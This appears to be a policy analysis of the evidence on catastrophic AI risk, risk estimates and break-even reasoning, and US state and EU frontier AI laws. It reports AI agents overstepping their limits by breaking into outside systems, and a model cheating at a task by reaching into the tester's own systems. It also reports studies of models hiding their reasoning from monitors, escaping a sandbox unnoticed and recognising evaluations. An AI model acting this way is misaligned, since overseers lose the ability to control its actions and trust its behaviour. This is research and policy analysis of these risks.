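- The trial used models such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which developers had replaced by the time the results came out in May 2026.
- Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times. Determined criminals spend longer getting around refusals.
- Aguirre and colleagues studied what people achieve with AI help, while many of Anthropic's attackers had built systems in which agents did the work.
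- A trial measures the average participant, whereas a threat report describes the few attackers who succeeded.

The last point matters most for policy because a catastrophic attack needs only one capable group, and AI could help that group a lot even if its average effect is small. But the trial is also a reason to doubt that AI has already turned millions of beginners into competent hackers.

Neither source provides much evidence about the most capable models. Anthropic's own tests showed that Claude Mythos Preview could find critical software flaws without human help. AISI, which has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, found in its 2025 trends report that they were becoming competitive with human experts. Yet Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the eight months that its September report covers. That may be because vetting and filters worked,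 because few attackers had access, or because the company did not detect the misuse. The damage so far came from models well below the frontier.

None of these attacks caused the kind of harm that frontier laws are mainly about, such as a long power cut with many deaths. At one energy company, the criminals claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic does not report that they did so. Even without modern AI, though, the NotPetya malware that spread around the world in 2017 cost about $10 billion by an American government estimate. Predicting a similar attack with AI therefore means extrapolating from a known kind of disaster and a demonstrated ability, which requires much less extrapolation than predicting a pandemic from a virology quiz.

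### Loss of control

Assessing the risk of loss of control requires evidence on whether models do harmful things that nobody asked for and, separately, on whether people could still notice and stop them.

Incidents in 2026 settled the first question, at least for small harms. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and agents in AISI's own tests went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of its work in the autumn. In another AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's own systems, which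 set off an alarm but did no damage.

In each case, the model was trying to complete a task or cheat at one. None of the reports describes a model that sought power for its own sake or that its operators could not switch off. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents sometimes ignore limits, but only indirect evidence that humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. Developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down while it works. In May, AISI forecast that this kind of oversight would probably erode unless people acted to preserve it. The forecast, described in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, was based partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence &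 Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The first measurement was how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down its reasoning, because a monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning. 小小 reports that, under this condition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

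The researchers also told models to leave certain subjects out of their written reasoning. Newer models were better at this, though they struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can hide part of their reasoning on request, but not how often they do so unprompted.

In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

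This test measured whether the model could escape, not whether it would choose to. The researchers told it to escape, switched off its safeguards and used a weak sandbox. Most developers would use a monitor that also reads the model's reasoning. The results fit LeCun's argument that better sandboxes prevent accidents, but fit less well with the hope that a developer can rely on the same monitor for each new generation of models.

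Good behaviour in a test of a model's inclinations is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere if it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't show that the model is secretly hostile, but Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on the argument that developers would discover a deceptive system during testing, and the finding weakens that argument.

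### What 272 experts expect

No experiment can measure the chance of a global catastrophe, so researchers ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

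The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. These thresholds are far higher than those in frontier safety laws, several of which start at 50 deaths or $1 billion.

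The researchers asked for one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
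| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17 percent | 9 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures. Even with precautions, they put every risk at 5 percent or higher.

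They also rated developers of general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, as the most responsible for dealing with nearly all of the risks. They rated users and the people affected as the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues argue that if one model can help with hacking, disinformation and weapons, a safeguard in that model can reduce many risks at once, while deployers and users would often act too late or on too small a scale.

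This finding contradicts the claim that only those who misuse AI should be responsible, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the questionnaire's use of "responsibility" combined who can address a risk, who ought to, and who causes it. An expert who thinks developers can help may not think a court should make them pay. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values, which more data would not resolve. The experts also did not assess whether any particular safeguard works or what it costs.

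### How far to trust the panel

The probabilities deserve even more caution. The participants study AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI are more likely to join such a panel. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 20 percent took part. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Each estimate is based on answers from between 34 and 163 people, and 79 percent of the whole panel came from Europe or North America.

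The question's format may also have raised the estimates. People asked to distribute 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in every box, even if the true chance of the worst outcome is one in a thousand. That might explain why every risk got at least 5 percent, including several that are hard to imagine killing a million people by 2030. The definition also combines a financial loss of $100 billion with a million deaths, which is much less likely, and the published percentages do not separate the two.

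A simple calculation shows how strange the figures look together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 percent.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several headings. They are right, but people who see "18 of 24" in a headline may well read it that way.

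Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as the deaths of 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude. This is loose agreement, since an estimate of 10 percent would agree with one of 1 percent. The study is best read as evidence of which dangers specialists rank highest and whom they expect to act. It does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such probabilities lack a sound method.

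The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviews research instead of polling opinion. Bengio chaired it, and a large international group of experts wrote it. On biology, it notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. On loss of control, it says that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones. This assessment is more restrained than the panel's. It also predates the summer's incidents and AISI's December measurements, so its statement about existing systems describes an earlier generation.

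### Grading the scenarios

The evidence is strongest for harms that are serious but limited, and it thins out as the imagined harm grows.

| Scenario | Grade | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spies and criminals use AI agents to steal data from many organisations | Observed harm | Nobody outside the companies has measured how much AI added |
| AI agents break into outside systems without instructions to do so | Observed harm, on a small scale | Most cases come from security tests with reduced safeguards |
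| A model gives expert-level help with planning work on a dangerous virus | Demonstrated capability | Nobody has tested whether the plans work |
| A model escapes a weak sandbox without alerting a monitor | Demonstrated capability, when asked | How often a model would try unprompted |
| An AI-run cyberattack shuts down essential services or costs billions | Extrapolation, from close precedents | No such attack has happened |
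| A novice uses AI to make and release a dangerous virus | Extrapolation | The best trial found no significant benefit, but used models from 2025 |
| An AI system escapes human control for good | Extrapolation | No test covers the whole path, and models may recognise tests |

These grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. An extrapolation can still be correct, and some of these gaps exist because nobody could ethically fill them.

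Other gaps are easier to close. Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models, more participants and some trained biologists could strengthen or weaken the case for the virus scenario. Hacking trials that let participants direct teams of agents would also help, because the attackers in Anthropic's reports now work this way.

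## Does uncertainty about a risk count against binding law?

Legislators can sometimes judge a rule without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, using what economists call break-even analysis. They work out how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs, then ask whether the true probability is plausibly higher or lower.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a frontier safety law costs $500 million a year, counting both compliance and the useful work it delays. It removes a fifth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is *p*, the law prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × *p* × $1 trillion a year. It breaks even when

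p = $500 million ÷ (0.2 × $1 trillion) = 0.25 percent,

or one chance in 400 each year. The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 percent |
| The law costs $5 billion a year | 2.5 percent |
| The law removes only 2 percent of the risk | 2.5 percent |
| The catastrophe would cost $10 billion | 25 percent |
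| The catastrophe would cost $16 trillion, one estimate of what COVID-19 cost the United States | About 0.016 percent |

If the law prevented only disasters costing $1 billion, the threshold in several frontier laws, it could never pay for itself. Even if such a disaster were certain every year, cutting the risk by a fifth would save $200 million a year. The case for an expensive law therefore depends on disasters much larger than that threshold.

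People disagree about whether such a law would work as much as they disagree about the danger. Suppose one legislator puts the yearly chance at 1 percent but thinks the law would remove only 2 percent of the risk, because attackers would switch to foreign models. She votes against it because she expects it to save only $200 million a year. Her colleague puts the chance at 0.3 percent but votes for the law because he thinks it would remove a fifth of the risk, saving $600 million a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, the restriction would not be justified however likely the harm is.

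Some economists would spend far more than $500 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, or about $300 billion in the United States, was justified even ignoring future generations. In an earlier draft, Jones compared this with the pandemic, when the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. But the comparison relies on experts' guesses about AI, and the result depends on how much risk the money would remove.

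### When nobody can supply the probability

The law professor Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities, which the economist Frank Knight distinguished from ordinary risk in 1921. Break-even analysis can still work in these cases if the possible benefits fall within a known range. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, wherever in that range the true figure falls. The analysis fails if the benefits could be either above or below the cost, and published estimates of AI risk are so far apart that they fall on both sides of almost any break-even point.

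In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates cannot justify costly policies. They argue that a government must be able to explain its use of power and should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They consider this especially important when a policy burdens some people more than others, as restricting open-weight models would.

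Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. Tokson is right about that, although his own case relies heavily on a survey of AI experts, whose estimates have the weaknesses of all such guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that legislators owe the public an explanation, but legislators can give one without claiming to know the probability of harm. They can set out what a law costs, what harm it could prevent, and how likely that harm would have to be to justify the law.

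Narayanan and Kapoor's own test is that a policy should fit a range of risk estimates and be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A reader quoted this test in a comment on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil. It is too strict as a general rule. Fire insurance would fail it, because insuring a house that cannot burn wastes money.

A single probability can also hide how little an expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three they haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Similarly, two experts might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, one with strong evidence for that figure and the other with almost no evidence either way. Research could change the second expert's estimate a lot, so the case for waiting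 to legislate depends partly on which kind of expert legislators listen to.

### What is waiting worth?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe is either 1 percent or 0.01 percent, with even odds, and that a year of research would show which. The $500 million law would prevent $2 billion of expected losses a year in the first case and only $20 million in the second. Over ten years, legislators could expect these net benefits:

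| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass a law that nobody can repeal | $5.1 billion |
| Wait a year, then pass the law only if the risk is high | About $6.8 billion |
| Pass the law now and repeal it after a year if the risk is low | About $7.3 billion |

Waiting is better than a permanent law because it avoids all ten years of pointless costs if the risk turns out to be low. But a law that legislators can undo is better still, because it also protects people during the first year. This supports expiry dates and compulsory reviews.

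Laws can be hard to repeal, and some of their effects are permanent. A startup that closes because of a law will not reopen if the law is repealed. Delay can also do permanent harm, because nobody can reverse an epidemic or recall published model weights. Whether hasty law or delay is the greater concern depends on the law. A ban on releasing a model could do lasting damage to a company, but a duty to report accidents probably would not.

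Waiting also helps only if someone does the research. If the developers hold the evidence and have no duty to share it, legislators may know no more after a year's delay. Federal guidance in force until 2023 let agencies postpone a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein notes that an agency usually cannot calculate those costs, because it lacks the information it is waiting for.

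### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a possible danger before anyone has proved it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a strong form in which whoever creates a potential risk bears the burden of proof, and governments must regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

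Delaying a powerful AI model might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay a cancer treatment. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) uses a simple model to estimate how much risk people would accept for AI's benefits. People who care mostly about consumption, and who quickly tire of having more of it, would accept at most about a 2 percent chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for rapid economic growth. If AI also halved death rates, similarly cautious people would accept about a 25 percent chance. These results are not advice, but they show why a regulator has to weigh the risks of delaying AI as well as the risks of releasing it.

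Tokson defends a narrower rule, *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes this rule seriously when nobody can assign probabilities, but thinks it works best when people give up little by following it. A law that stopped AI development would not meet that condition, because it would eliminate enormous gains in health and wealth along with the worst case. Following maximin for every conceivable catastrophe could also use up all the money needed to address more likely dangers.

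However, Sunstein supports some precautions. In an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he accepts spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism. His 2024 article goes further and supports strong protective measures where a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be unwise. His reasoning supports cheap precautions against AI catastrophes much more clearly than expensive ones.

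AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects instead that precautionary risk frameworks suit general-purpose models badly. The think tank prefers rules for specific applications, which is mainly a view about where to regulate.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before legislators pursue "highly committal" policy, because a law might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, more transparency, and an early warning system that included tests and reports of real incidents. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses, so people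 who disagreed about the future could still agree on what to do if a given danger appeared.

Transformer pointed out that many people calling for evidence-based policy at the time were critics of SB 1047, and that the phrase implied the bill lacked evidence. The statement did not specify which policies count as highly committal. SB 1047 would have been hard to classify because it combined paperwork and audits with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

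Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others, and a good record can mislead them, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded.

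Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from *process* rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

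This distinction resolves much of the dispute, since Bommasani and colleagues also asked for transparency and incident reports. But Casper and colleagues dismiss the costs of process rules too quickly. They call the downside of an unnecessary registration practically negligible, which is plausible for a form but less so for an outside audit of a small company. They also object that five of the seventeen academics had undisclosed ties to companies. This is a fair criticism of the statement, but it does not refute the argument.

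California's expert group, which Newsom had convened around the time of the veto, published its findings in June 2025. It included some of the same people, with Li as one of its three leaders and Bommasani as a lead writer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They accepted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, while keeping the focus on marginal risk.

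They also warned that the chance to set good rules may not last. Researchers had described weaknesses in computer security years before 1988, when a student's experimental program spread to 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. By the time the internet became a commercial network, many insecure designs were too entrenched to replace easily. Perault cites the same history as an example of successful restraint, because Congress left the internet's protocols alone. Both readings are partly right, since the open design brought huge benefits but also left users with security problems that persist today.

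The group's motto was "trust but verify". It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm after release.

### Why both sides can accept disclosure

Disclosure rules are cheap, so they can be worthwhile even if they remove little risk. In the invented example, a disclosure law that cost $10 million a year and removed 1 percent of the risk would break even at a yearly chance of 0.1 percent. That is less than half the chance needed to justify the $500 million law.

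Disclosure rules also produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Sceptics can expect the reports to show that the danger is small, and worried people can expect an early warning, so neither group has to concede anything about the probability first. Disclosure leaves developers free to publish model weights, and if a legislature later repeals the rules, no products will have been destroyed.

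However, a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and companies may disclose only what makes them look good. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design flaw in an email, a lawyer may later show it to a jury. A duty to document risks counters this incentive to keep them out of writing, but only if someone checks the documents. Companies may also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

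### Tobacco and golden rice

Tobacco is the standard example of doubt delaying a law that people needed. Several studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The California group recounts how tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied for this weak wording, and federal law then overrode stronger state efforts. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with state and territorial governments for at least $200 billion over 25 years.

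The comparison between tobacco and AI is limited because smokers were already dying in numbers that statisticians could count, and no such count exists for an AI catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* also notes that some AI company leaders draw attention to the dangers, although a cynic might say this helps them influence the rules. The tobacco case is therefore strong evidence for making companies disclose what they know, but weaker evidence for restricting what they build.

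Genetically modified food is a plausible example of the opposite mistake. In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, which is engineered to contain a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The Philippines did not approve the rice for commercial planting until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024. Sunstein warns that strict precautions against modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition, and says older arguments for treating these crops as a potential catastrophe now look badly out of date.

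Regulation caused only part of the delay. The first version of the rice contained too little of the substance, and breeders needed years to develop varieties that farmers would want. It is hard to say how many children earlier approval would have helped.

The tobacco industry escaped a cheap duty to tell people what it knew, while golden rice needed official permission before farmers could grow it. This difference favours starting with disclosure and demanding better evidence before requiring permission. But legislators who acted late on tobacco could still protect the next generation of smokers. They might not get a second chance with an engineered virus, which is the best reason not to insist on disclosure first for every danger.

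### If catastrophe is so unlikely, why fear liability?

The industry's objection to liability is hard to reconcile with its claim that the risks are speculative. Suppose a developer thinks its models have a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. Its expected damages are $100,000 a year, less than it pays a single engineer. A developer that believed this should hardly mind a law making it liable for catastrophes.

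One answer is that lawsuits are expensive even when the company wins. If people bring 20 suits a year over lesser harms and each costs $5 million to defend, the company spends $100 million, a thousand times its expected damages from catastrophes. This is a good objection to broad liability for anything a user does, but a weak one to a law that applies only after, say, 100 deaths, because without catastrophes there will be few suits. It is stronger against Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses. Companies may also face legal costs without regulation. The California group observes that courts tend to step in when legislators do not act, and argues that companies with published and independently checked safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits.

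A developer might also fear mistaken verdicts. So many people use AI that whoever carries out the next major cyberattack will probably have asked a chatbot something. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion attack that would have happened without AI, and a 5 percent chance that a court would wrongly blame the developer for it. The developer's expected damages from this error are $5 million a year, 50 times those from catastrophes its models really cause. A developer can fear this and still believe that AI is safe, which removes much of the contradiction.

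The risk of wrongly blaming a developer supports a strict test of causation more than it supports immunity. SB 1047, for example, covered only harms that a model had caused or materially enabled. Courts can make the opposite mistake and clear a developer whose model did contribute to the harm. A company that worries only about wrongful blame should be willing to negotiate over the standard of proof.

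The remaining answer is that insurers typically exclude catastrophic AI risks, and a small chance of ruin may worry managers and lenders far more than its expected cost suggests. Yet if insurers were confident that the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss was one in a million, the expected cost of covering it would be only $10,000 a year. They may refuse because they cannot estimate the chance, or because one flaw could produce claims from many customers at once. Either reason fits an unknown risk much better than one known to be tiny.

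A company can consistently say that the risk is unknown and that it fears unlimited liability. This gives it a reasonable case for a cap on liability or a shared insurance scheme, but a much weaker case for no liability at all, because other people would then bear the same unknown risk with less knowledge of the models and no control over them.

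## What have California, New York, Illinois and the European Union required of developers?

After SB 1047 failed, American state legislators settled on disclosure requirements. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of its text. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. By early December 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws whose main duties had taken effect.

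### Three similar laws

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement methods, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The comparison below uses the text of each law, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

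| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for safety plans and audits |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
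| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
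| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General, with the state emergency agency |
| Private lawsuits | Existing rights remain; protected employees can sue over retaliation | Existing rights remain; no new right to sue | Existing rights remain; no new right to sue |

The main requirement is a safety plan, a public document in which a large developer must explain how it approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The developer must then follow its plan. If it promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons and skips the test, the Attorney General can sue. But none of the three laws sets a minimum standard of safety,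 so a developer that promises only a cursory test and carries it out has probably complied.

Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to officials or the incident reports through freedom of information requests.

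New York's version gives officials more information, funding and authority. A large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can also write rules that require further reports. It will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which matters because outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, so they can't tell whether the law covers it.

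Illinois was the first state to require audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit does not certify that a model is safe, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan could pass.

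### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and what the model does. A risk qualifies only if it involves a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York and Illinois copied this wording.

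The last condition excludes a good deal of misuse. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a power grid, the attack may fall outside the definition, however much damage it does, because a human supervised it. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. The narrower wording is a concession to the misuse objection, whether or not the drafters intended it. Biological weapons are the main exception, since the laws cover a model that helps a human make one.

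All three laws also keep SB 1047's test of marginal risk by excluding information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere. And they don't count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still, as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the breach and that Wiener called this a mistake. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and were taking a hacking test at the time. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly,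 and would have required a report if a model acting without a user's request had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

SB 53 was still more relevant to the breach than a law that applied only to released models or malicious users would have been. It requires a developer's plan to address models that get around oversight during internal use, and a company that broke its own plan while running such a test could face a penalty.

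The computing threshold also appears to leave out most of the leading models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026, one trained by OpenAI and two by xAI, and that about fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because small models might be as dangerous as large ones, yet SB 53 also uses model size to decide who is covered, and adds a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged the problem and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Wrongly excluding a company does less harm under a disclosure law, because the company only escapes some reporting. It could do much more harm if legislators later attached stricter duties to the same definition.

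### What disappeared after SB 1047

| SB 1047 | The three enacted laws |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the company's own plan |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No such ban |
| Be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Undergo outside audits | Illinois only |
| Duties for some companies that fine-tune models and for operators of large computing clusters | No duties for cluster operators, or for fine-tuners that stay below the computing threshold |
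| Attorney General can seek damages | Civil penalties only |
| First penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or at least about $10 million at the maximum | First penalty of up to $1 million |

New York narrowed its bill in the same way after the legislature passed it in June 2025. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the bill required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster killing more than 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. It also would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The amended law contains neither duty. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, from what JD Supra reports as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

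Hochul's explanation was that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This complaint about vagueness doesn't depend on either of the industry's two objections.

Despite the misuse objection, all three laws place their safety duties on developers, not on users or ordinary deployers, which is the opposite of what a16z's slogan recommends. The laws are much closer to the objection on liability. None makes a developer pay victims when someone misuses its model, and New York's expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

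That clause does not create immunity, because all three laws preserve existing rights and remedies. The family of the hospital patient killed by ransomware in the earlier example could still sue for negligence. The laws may help the family, because a developer that ignored its own published plan would have breached a safety statute, which is strong evidence of carelessness.

The objection that the risks are speculative led legislators to choose duties that would tell them more about the danger, though they did not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence for later decisions. It also describes some risks that had been hypothetical as "serious, documented concerns" by November 2026. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that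 receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

In its comparison of state bills, CSIS notes that SB 53 was the first to include loss of control as a separate risk. Legislators added this scenario, which critics find the most speculative, while they were weakening developers' duties. They seem to have found it easier to name an uncertain danger once doing so committed companies to little more than paperwork.

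How much industry persuasion shaped SB 53 is unclear. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. For instance, legislators added outside evaluations in July 2025 but removed them before the bill passed. But Newsom's experts had also recommended transparency, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators could have supported SB 53 for those reasons without being lobbied.

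### The European Union's rules for general models

The European Union nearly accepted the misuse objection for general models. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general models that other products build on. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would have followed codes of conduct and published descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had their own AI companies to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which both opposed strict rules.

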